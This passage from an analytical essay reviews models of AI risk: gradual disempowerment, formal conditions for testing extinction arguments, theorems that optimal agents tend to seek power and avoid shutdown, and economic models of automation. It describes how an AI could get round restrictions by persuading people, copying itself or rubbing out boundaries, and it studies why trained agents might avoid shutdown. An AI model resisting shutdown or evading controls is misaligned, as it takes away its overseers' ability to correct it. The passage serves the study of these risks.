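These analysts each add a few missing links to a list of steps. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas spread through human minds, so a culture that ruined the people who held it would tend to disappear with them. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, economies, states and cultures will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

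At present, the economy, the state and culture help to correct one another. A government can tax a company that exploits people, voters with strong values can replace the government, and people with money can support the culture they prefer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these corrections may all fail together, because each relies on people being needed.

Kulveit has since complained that people respond by passing the problem to someone else. When he says that automation could take away people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that a state which no longer relies on people's work and taxes may become less responsive to them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he raises culture, they suggest that economics or government may have a solution. He has found this particularly common among specialists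 in one of these fields, including economists. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but it treats as fixed what the next specialist is worried about.

A toy calculation shows how this could mislead everyone involved. The economy, the state and culture each start with a score of 100 for how well they serve people today. Half of each score comes from that system's direct need for people, and half from the average score of the other two. AI then reduces the direct need by 40% in all three.

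An economist who assumes that the state and culture stay at 100 predicts that the economy will fall to 30 + 50 = 80. Experts on the state and on culture make the same assumption about the other two, and each also predicts 80. But all three fall, so each supports the others less, and they settle at 60, which is 30 plus half of 60. Studying each one alone underestimates the fall even more when the three depend more on one another. If 80% of each score came from the other two, instead of half, each specialist would predict 12 + 80 = 92, but all three would still settle at 60.

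Simon argued that weak links between the parts of a system matter little in the short run but can matter in the long run. Someone forecasting next year's wages can therefore probably leave culture out. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about change over a much longer period, when the weaker links have had time to take effect. The calculation uses a single score for each of the three, but nobody has shown that such scores would be good enough, or measured how strong the links are.

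### The reply

The AI researcher Tom Davidson isn't convinced that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. If nobody earns wages, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. People with money will continue to decide which films and ideas succeed, even if AI makes all of them.

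As for the state, Davidson can't see how the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would lose control if their AI were aligned. There are few of them, which makes agreement easier, and truthful AI advisers would warn them in time. Most other people might lose all their influence, but that is concentration of power, which other researchers already study. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

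Kulveit answered that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves, he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with aligned AI. Davidson's claim would hold if "aligned" meant something far more ambitious, such as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Kulveit also pointed out that people own capital only as long as a state enforces their property rights. One of his co-authors added that pensioners who lose their pensions may starve, whereas workers who lose their savings can live on their wages.

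Kulveit also doubted that the people formally in charge would remain in charge in practice. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king has very little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power so peacefully. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and his son James II was deposed, so the example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

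Another of the paper's authors raised a case that doesn't fit neatly under either of Davidson's headings. Researchers might solve alignment but find that aligned systems are slower or more expensive, so that companies under competitive pressure don't use the solution. Either the competition or the drawbacks of aligned systems would do little harm of this kind alone, but together they are dangerous, which makes this an interaction in the technical sense. Davidson can fairly call the result misalignment, but someone who studied only alignment techniques would miss the role of competitive pressure in causing it.

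Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies whose systems don't seek power but keep diverting resources to worthless ends. People who see the problem are reluctant to use these systems, so they fall behind people who use them, and public opinion drifts towards excusing what is happening. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. He also agreed that power could become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it, which is a different mechanism from a coup even if the outcome is similar.

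One commenter noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their own people. History can't show how much of that safety depended on governments needing people to work, because those governments always did.

Davidson would leave most of the work until the problems appear, because gradual change gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. This is sensible if the failures come one at a time. In the toy calculation, if AI reduces only the economy's direct need for people by 40%, the economy settles at 76, and the state and culture, both at 92, are still strong enough to correct it. If people notice only when all three are already at 60, they will have to ask for help from a government that has less reason to give it.

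## Can a model be simple enough to solve and still inform us about AI risk?

A model can leave out most of the world and still settle an argument, as long as it contains what the argument is about. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, illustrate this with a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob thinks it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there.

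To check this, Alice and Bob can draw the Earth as a flat line, let the Moon slide along a parallel line, and ignore gravity. The Moon is about 384,000 km away and moves at about 1 km per second. A rocket travelling at a steady 11 km per second gets there in just under ten hours. By then the Moon has moved about 35,000 km, roughly ten times its own width, so Bob is right. To hit even the edge of the Moon, the rocket would have to fly at about 220 km per second.

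This model is wrong in almost every respect. For example, it ignores that a real rocket slows down as it climbs. But correcting that mistake would only strengthen Bob's argument, because a slower rocket gives the Moon even more time to move away. A model in which the Moon stands still would be useless, because Bob's argument couldn't arise in it. One in which the Moon moves but has no width would be useless too, because nobody could say how far the Moon has to move before the rocket misses.

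In *Which Model Properties are Necessary for Evaluating an Argument?*, Kovarik and Mattsson (2024) point out that Alice and Bob are testing Bob's argument that the rocket will miss, which is easier than predicting what the rocket will do. The rocket might explode soon after launch or hit a satellite, but they don't need to understand fuel or satellites to judge his argument. The drawback is that even if his argument is bad, the rocket could still miss for another reason. Yudkowsky also wrote about a rocket to the Moon, but he used it to defend working on concepts before anyone has a system to test.

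### A hypothesis about extreme optimisation

Goodhart's law is the observation that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Kovarik and colleagues study a much more drastic version, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is the hypothesis that virtually any goal someone could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme.

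They take no side on whether this is true. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns an AI with unlimited ability to optimise and leaves open whether anyone could build one. Someone who thinks AI poses little danger in practice could accept it.

Nobody can safely test the hypothesis by experiment, and even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues therefore ask what a theorist would need in order to test an argument for the hypothesis on paper. They choose an argument with four steps:

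1. People can't specify exactly what they value, because ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt the world, because it can use almost anything as material or energy.
3. Humans need their bodies and surroundings to survive, so enough disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because the real world offers too many ways round them.

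### Six conditions

Each step leads to a condition that a model must meet before anyone can use it to test that step. Kovarik and colleagues label these conditions NC1 to NC4.

Under NC1, the things people care about can't be basic building blocks of the model. For example, a model in which an agent has two buttons, marked "help" and "harm", leaves out the difficulty of specifying what counts as harm, so it can't show whether that difficulty matters.

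NC2 requires that the agent be able to change or dismantle almost anything, since otherwise it has little to gain from disruption. Gather Town, a virtual venue for online conferences, fails this condition because its many parts are inert, so nobody can, for example, break up the furniture for raw materials.

The model also needs outcomes that represent human extinction (NC3). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a player can crash the boat, which we might interpret as the captain's death, but nothing in the game could represent human extinction.

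NC4 requires the agent to have at least one way of getting round restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a powerful robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. It could persuade a person to act for it, copy its program to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of. A model therefore needs other agents that respond flexibly, a way for the agent to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the model's own world, or effects that the agent's designer doesn't know about. A copy of the Earth built in the computer game Minecraft would fail this condition, although it could meet the first three.

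The remaining two conditions don't depend on the argument. One of them, NC0, requires the modeller to have at least tried to represent the real thing reasonably accurately. The rules of chess accurately describe what people do when they play chess, but they are a poor guide to a war between two medieval kingdoms, because nobody chose them to represent one. Without this condition, a theorist could invent a world that gives whatever answer they want.

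The last condition, FS, is roughly that the model can be solved. For any goal of interest, an outstanding team of experts should be able to find a strategy and prove that it is near-optimal. Some kinds of poker meet this condition, but the real world doesn't, and neither would a perfect simulation of it. A model that fails only FS can still be useful for experiments, but it won't support rigorous proofs.

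### Too complex to analyse?

NC1 to NC4 each seem to make a model more complicated, whereas FS requires it to be simple. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that any model meeting all the conditions may be too complex to analyse. If so, theorists couldn't evaluate the risk of extinction rigorously, and experimenters could do so only by building more and more powerful AI. The risk might then be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not it is real. Kovarik and Mattsson add that, at least for testing the arguments they know of, basically all the formal models AI researchers have considered so far are uninformative about AI risk.

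The claim that such a model is impossible is a conjecture, offered without proof. One reason to take it seriously is that even a model with very simple rules can be impossible to solve. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns can copy themselves, which is one way of meeting NC4. Yet mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict whether a given pattern will die out.

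However, FS may be stricter than necessary. A theorist can sometimes prove that most optimal strategies share a property without finding any of them.

Kovarik and colleagues also allow that the question might split into independent parts, each of which a theorist could study in a manageable model. Kovarik and Mattsson make a similar concession when they limit their method to "straightforward" tests, where someone models the argument as given and plugs in the data. A cleverer person might break the argument up first. The results would have to be recombined with care, because one step can change how likely the next is, as in the earlier example of five steps with a common cause.

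Theorists have tried this with part of the second step, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to seek resources and power.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that very capable AI systems with quite different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, a pattern Nick Bostrom later called *instrumental convergence*. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants a particular pixel of a webcam image to be blue, and a third wants people to look happy. All three will do better if they stay switched on, get more computing power and stop anyone from changing their goals, even if they don't value these things for their own sake.

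Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suspected that people were projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, presented at a major AI conference in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to make the question precise enough for a proof.

They used *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The rule depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so it doesn't matter how the agent got there. Each state also has a reward. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen. The agent tries to maximise

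r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the agent cares about the future. At γ = 0.5, a reward at the next step counts half as much as one now. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* is one that no other policy can beat.

Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a very small example in which an agent can either eat candy for ever, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate for ever and hugging a friend for ever. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

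If γ is close to 1, nearly all of the agent's reward comes from the state it ends up in. Candy, chocolate and the hug are equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three are available only to an agent that waits, so waiting is optimal two times in three. But if only the next step's reward counts, the agent compares candy with the reward for the waiting state, and the chance that waiting is optimal falls to one half.

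Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent can do from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. So when γ is close to 1, an agent eating candy has a power of 1/2, because it has one possible future, and an agent that is waiting has a power of 2/3, because it has two. In this example, the action that gives the agent more power is also optimal for most reward functions.

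### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues' published theorems do not require the rewards to be drawn at random, as the example does. They apply to any set of rewards, and an action is favoured by "most" reward functions if it is favoured in most of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. Suppose the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Candy gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so waiting is best in the other four.

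They proved that at least as many shuffles favour one action as another if the first action leads to a region of states that contains a copy of the region the second leads to, and the agent has no other way into either region. The main idea of the proof is to swap rewards. Whenever candy is the best end state, swapping its reward with chocolate's makes waiting best, so every shuffle that favours candy has a partner that favours waiting. This argument doesn't require calculating an optimal policy for a complicated environment.

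Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state that an agent can never leave. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run and could settle in many other states, most ways of shuffling rewards among the states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck with the "game over" screen, but staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though they are nothing like the game's usual score.

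Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for environments with finitely many states, agents that can see the whole state, and optimal policies, and they noted that real trained systems are rarely optimal. They also gave an example in which moving to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for most goals it is a detour. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would often accumulate resources at the expense of others.

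The candy example can't test the argument for extinction, because it contains no humans and the agent can't dismantle anything. The theorems also hold in much larger models, including ones with states that represent extinction, but only if the model has the right symmetries. Even then, the agent's reward function is usually outside the modelled world, so the agent can't tamper with it. The theorems are therefore best understood as a test of one step in the argument.

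### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even this step needs more than the theorems provide. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

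Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show more than that power would be useful to an agent. It also has to show more than that the agent would seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, which means putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity would do that too.

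In Thorstad's next objection, designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If eight such states replace the candy in the earlier example, then by the same counting argument, entering Dreamland is best eight times in ten. So if the argument is sound, engineers could make AI safe by adding enough of these harmless states.

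A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but if it is right, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This objection seems to me his most damaging, because the number of states depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world. A defender can add that real outcomes, unlike numbers of sheep, differ in ways that matter to many goals. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals AI systems will have, and the counting argument was meant to work without such an assumption.

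Thorstad also objects to shuffling the rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Robbery gets the higher reward in half of the possible shuffles. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest reward in three quarters of the shuffles, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing and what he has learned, and an AI system's goals will likewise depend on its training.

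This is right about individual agents, but it helps only if training reliably gives AI systems good goals. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model can recognise a bad interpretation of its instructions, but much weaker evidence of how it would act if it had the power.

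Thorstad also draws on another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow. By Thorstad's account, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower people. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that we can't show that AI systems will seek power in a problematic way without assuming more about what they want.

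In May 2023, Turner added a note to his blog post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. During training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network, and the resulting network need not try to get reward at all. We therefore can't directly infer how a trained network will behave from a theorem about which policies maximise reward.

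In the same note, Turner pointed readers to a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which drops the unrealistic assumption that agents are optimal. It covers many ways of making decisions, as long as changing some parameter, such as what the agent values, can redirect the choice from one set of outcomes to another. However, it doesn't show which parameters training will produce.

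### Adding training to the model

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to fill this gap. They start from the set of goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so its behaviour fit the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

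Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of these compatible goals at random. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for some other states repeatedly. So for shutdown to be optimal, its reward must be higher than the reward for any of those states.

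If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on optimal. The new goal is just as compatible with training, because neither state came up in training. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

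Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and say they would like to see them relaxed. One is that rewards are never negative. If most states carried a penalty, an agent could avoid further penalties by shutting down. They also assume that the discount factor γ is high, so that the agent cares enough about rewards far in the future for repeated visits to a state to matter.

The assumption that training picks a goal at random is harder to defend. An agent that fetched the coin in every training level and then ran in circles when the coin moved would also have behaved perfectly in training, but the real agent did something much simpler. Training seems to favour some compatible goals heavily over others, whereas Krakovna and Kramar's count weights them all equally. Shutdown avoidance could therefore be more or less likely than n/(n + 1). An agent that had always kept moving in training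 might carry on out of something like habit, while one that had often obeyed an instruction to stop might also obey it in a new situation.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of limited use for predicting what AI systems will do. Predictions should be more reliable if the systems have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The candy example gives one reason. If waiting made 99 end states available instead of two, waiting would be optimal for 99% of reward functions, so the details of the agent's goal would matter less.

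Turner and colleagues showed that, in many simple environments, a wide range of goals gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, provided that the agent pursues its goal well and cares about the long run. The agent doesn't need a human-like desire for power, which answers the sceptics who thought the idea came from projecting human ambition onto machines.

A simple model doesn't give us the probability that a trained AI system will resist shutdown, because that depends on which goals training produces and how consistently the system pursues them. Thorstad expects reasonable training to rule out the worst goals, while Krakovna and Kramar treat all goals compatible with training as equally likely. Neither view follows from the mathematics. Researchers could compare these views by training many agents in slightly different ways, putting them in unfamiliar situations as in CoinRun, and counting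 how many accept shutdown.

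## What economic models of AI leave out, and whether it matters

Economists who study AI simplify as heavily as the theorists who study power-seeking, but many economic models produce numbers, which makes it easier to see the effect of adding back an omitted factor. Sometimes the result hardly changes. In other cases, adding one factor turns a large gain into a small one, or a rise in wages into a fall.

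### A formula for small gains

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

Here d log means a small proportional change, Aᵢ is the productivity of industry i, and λᵢ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales worth 4% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the economy's output rises by about 0.4%.

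In an efficient economy, the effect of a small productivity change in one industry on total output doesn't depend on who buys the industry's products or where its workers go next. Such an economy already uses its workers and materials where they are worth most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing, much as a small step from the top of a hill hardly changes your height. Hulten's theorem is therefore a first-order result. People can react to the change, but their reactions affect only the second-order and higher terms.

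Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, used a version of this theorem to estimate what AI would add to US productivity in ten years. He combined estimates from earlier studies. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within the decade. Where they did, it would cut labour costs by about 27%, or total costs by about 14.4%. Multiplying these gives

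0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% over the whole ten years. Acemoglu treats this as a ceiling, because the early experiments mostly involved tasks that are easy to learn.

Acemoglu's inputs are more open to question than his arithmetic. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision. The 27% is the average from two experiments, one on writing documents and one on customer service, and both used AI systems that are now several years old. If companies used AI for all of the affected work, the formula would give 2.9%, and if the savings were also twice as large, it would give 5.8%. Acemoglu also says he assumes that AI works by making tasks cheaper or workers more productive at them. The estimate would miss much of the benefit if AI mainly led to new products or faster scientific research.

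### When the change is large

Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so by Hulten's theorem a given loss of productivity should do the same damage in either. Baqaee and Farhi use this comparison to show that the theorem is right about very small losses in both industries but badly wrong about large ones. If Walmart's shops closed, people could shop elsewhere, but few of them could do their jobs without electricity.

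The difference depends largely on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people switch between two things when their relative prices change. If it is below 1, the two things are complements, and people spend a larger share of their money on whichever becomes scarce. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and people spend a smaller share on the scarce one because they switch to the other. At exactly 1, spending shares stay the same and Hulten's formula works for changes of any size. Many economic models assume an elasticity of 1 because it makes the mathematics easy.

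Suppose an economy needs two tasks, and its output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a and b are the productivity of the workers on each task. Both start at 1, and nobody changes jobs. Baqaee and Farhi's model gives this formula for two tasks of equal size with an elasticity of 0.5. Now let AI raise a while b stays at 1. Each task begins with half of all spending, so Hulten's theorem predicts output of √a.

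| Productivity in the first task | Actual output | Hulten's approximation | With the second-order term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 0.71 |

For a gain of 1%, the approximation is almost perfect. For a tenfold gain, it predicts that output will more than triple, but output less than doubles. No improvement in the first task, however large, can double output, because the second task has become a bottleneck. The first task's share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, so further progress in it raises output less and less. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such effects took 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

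The last column shows that putting omitted factors back one at a time can make an estimate worse. The second-order term corrects the estimate almost exactly for a doubling of productivity. For a hundredfold gain, it gives the absurd result that making workers a hundred times better at a task would leave everyone poorer.

Baqaee and Farhi also show that it matters whether workers can change jobs. Here is output after the same tenfold gain under different assumptions:

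| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | Workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.33 | 5.50 |

All six cases have the same first-order effect, so someone who knew only the two tasks' shares of spending couldn't tell them apart.

This barely changes Acemoglu's estimate under his own assumptions. He assumes modest savings on less than 5% of all work, so with an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers, the second-order term would lower his 0.66% by only about 0.05 percentage points. People who think his figure is far too low therefore have to argue that AI will do more work, or do it better, than he assumes, since complementarity would only lower the figure. But the same formula is unsuitable for an AI that does half of all work ten times as productively, which is closer to what analysts of AI risk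 have in mind.

Complements also make large losses worse. If productivity in the first task falls to a tenth of its former level, Hulten's formula predicts that output will fall to 0.32, but it falls to 0.18. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, almost three times the first-order figure of 0.23%. If hospitals, banks and shippers all come to rely on the same few AI services, a long outage could do far more damage than those services' share of GDP suggests.

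### More code, but not many more programs

Software development is one of the first industries where economists can check whether large gains in one task reach the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of their use of AI tools. They measured coding activity by counting commits, the changes a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

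Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They think people are the bottleneck at the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort.

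That estimate roughly fits the gap between coding and releases. In a hypothetical economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.25, a 180% gain in one task raises output by 24%, whereas Hulten's formula predicts 67%. Someone who carefully measured how much faster developers write code and multiplied by coding's share of the work would have expected far too large a gain in output.

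Other factors may explain part of the gap. Developers may save smaller changes more often when they work with an agent, or put more improvements into each release. Total usage may be flat because people have only so many hours to spend on apps.

The bottleneck may also be temporary. In the made-up economy, suppose AI later improves the second task by 180% as well. Output then rises by 126%, compared with only 24% when AI improved the first. The second improvement raises output so much more because the first has already happened, so the two interact in the technical sense. A forecaster who extrapolates from a decade of disappointing gains could therefore be wrong about what happens when AI takes over the last tasks that need people.

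### When no task needs a person

*We Won't be Missed* (Pascual Restrepo, 2025) starts from that point and openly makes two assumptions. The first is that AI will be able to do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, or *compute*. The second is that compute will keep growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or feeding people. Other work is supplementary, and his examples include crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. He proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

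Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and machines no longer depend on each other, so their contributions simply add up.

A worker then earns the value of the compute he saves. Suppose replacing one worker takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces $5 a day. Each worker earns $50 a day, so 100 workers earn $5,000. If there are 1,000 units of compute, they also earn $5,000, and labour gets half of all income. If there are 99,000 units, they earn $495,000. The workers still get $50 each, but their share of income falls to 1%. With supplementary work, some wages are lower than the cost of replacing the worker, but labour's share still goes to zero as compute grows.

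Restrepo also proves that total wages will be at least as high as they were before such AI existed. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and carried on as before, they would produce what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise output, so they must already produce and earn at least that much where they are. Restrepo notes that this argument fails if the economy also needs other finite resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for them. He adds that the total of wages and returns to those resources would still rise.

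Restrepo's proof compares the future with an economy that has no compute, which matters because people already work with machines. Suppose output is √(xy), where 100 machines do task x and one worker does task y. Output is 10, and in a competitive market the worker earns half of it. Then machines become able to do the worker's task as well as he does. The economy now has 101 equal workers, human and mechanical, and divides them evenly between the tasks. Output rises to 50.5, but each of the 101 earns only 0.5, so the human's wage falls by 90%. A person without machines would make 0.5 by doing both tasks himself, so Restrepo's theorem holds here even though the worker is much worse off than before.

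Restrepo allows for such falls. If compute is the main constraint on AI, he expects wages to change gradually, because companies automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. If algorithms are the main constraint, a breakthrough can automate a task at once, and workers who can't move to another task take a sudden pay cut.

He reaches another conclusion that depends on an omitted link. If AI also does scientific research, he finds that growth speeds up but doesn't explode. In his model, output grows at the rate

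g(1 + 1/β)

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40%. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If companies spend a fixed share of output on building more compute, each doubling of compute raises its own growth rate by about 26%, and each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. That is a growth explosion, at least until the economy runs short of something like energy or places to put the machines.

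Anton Korinek, another economist, works more with scenarios than with a single forecast. In 2024, he and Donghyun Suh ranked tasks by complexity and asked what happens to wages as machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain. They collapse if there is a hardest task and machines reach it, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. We can't tell from this model which scenario we are in, but it shows that we would need to find out whether the harder tasks will run out and how fast automation is moving relative to investment.

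### Who ends up with the money

If labour's share of income goes to zero, the distribution of income depends on who owns capital. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) say they think he was wrong about the past. If a person keeps buying hammers, there are eventually too few hands to use them, so each new hammer is worth less and the hands become more valuable. But if robots can swing the hammers and build more robots, returns to capital needn't fall in this way, and Piketty's claim could come true.

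A made-up example shows how quickly fortunes could diverge. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and both earn 10% a year on it without working or investing cleverly. One spends 2% of its wealth each year and the other spends 6%, so their fortunes grow by 8% and 4% a year. The thriftier family is 6.6 times as rich as the other after 50 years and 44 times as rich after 100.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) picks out the essay's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. He says he kept losing track of the parts of the argument, which include how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can cooperate. His complaint supports people who prefer simple models, because readers can't easily check an argument with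 so many parts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects to what the essay takes for granted. Trammell and Patel say they expect AI to replace all labour and to make the world stable enough for families to pass on their wealth. Mowshowitz says they also assume, without stating it, that the universe will continue to support humanity at all. Trammell has since discussed some of the politics, including whether autocracies could outgrow democracies, in Forethought's interview *will automation cause runaway inequality*. He also discusses how to measure whether capital has begun to reproduce itself, which would give economists something to check before the whole theory comes true.

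### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Kulveit made a broader complaint in a February 2026 essay. He says an economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, and nearly all the hard thinking goes into choosing what the numbers stand for. Economists make this choice by habits that suit a human economy, and Kulveit thinks most models of a world with very advanced AI are irrelevant or misleading as a result. He gives Acemoglu's paper and Trammell and Patel's essay as examples.

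Economic models often assume that only people consume. Companies make profits, but the money eventually goes to people, who spend it on things like food, travel and housing. If AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, they may spend money too. GDP could then grow tenfold while people consumed less than before, and an economist who used GDP to measure human welfare would wrongly conclude that people were much better off.

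Another simplification is to treat people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares our position relative to AI with that of a five-year-old among adults. Parents can change most of a child's preferences, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new. We protect children with special laws because they know much less than the adults around them. If AI systems understood us as well as parents understand a small child, a model in which everyone knows what they want and bargains for it would describe us poorly.

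Kulveit lists several more assumptions that AI could break:

- *Property is secure.* Ownership often amounts to a row in a database and, as Kulveit told Davidson, it depends on the state.
- *Firms have stable boundaries.* Companies exist partly because it is cheaper to give orders than to negotiate every task with outsiders, and AI could make both much cheaper.
- *We can count the competitors.* It is unclear whether thousands of copies of one AI system are one participant in a market or thousands.
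- *Capital and labour are different things.* A tractor can't learn a new job, and nobody can manufacture a farmer in an afternoon. An AI system could learn like a worker and multiply like a machine.

An economist who works on AI agreed with him in the comments and suggested that these assumptions persist because papers that make small changes to an established model are much easier to publish than papers that question its foundations. If so, agreement among published models is weak evidence that they are right, because models that share an assumption can all be wrong in the same way.

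Kulveit accepts two ways of dealing with the problem. An economist can broaden the analysis, following each question into politics or military technology where necessary, or narrow it to one mechanism and say clearly where the model applies. He objects to presenting narrow work as a forecast, which happens when the assumptions appear in the paper but are left out of the blog post and tweets. Rodrik, whom Kulveit cites with approval, similarly advises economists to know where each model applies.

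To show how much this could matter, Kulveit imagines an analysis that ignores ten crucial considerations. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only

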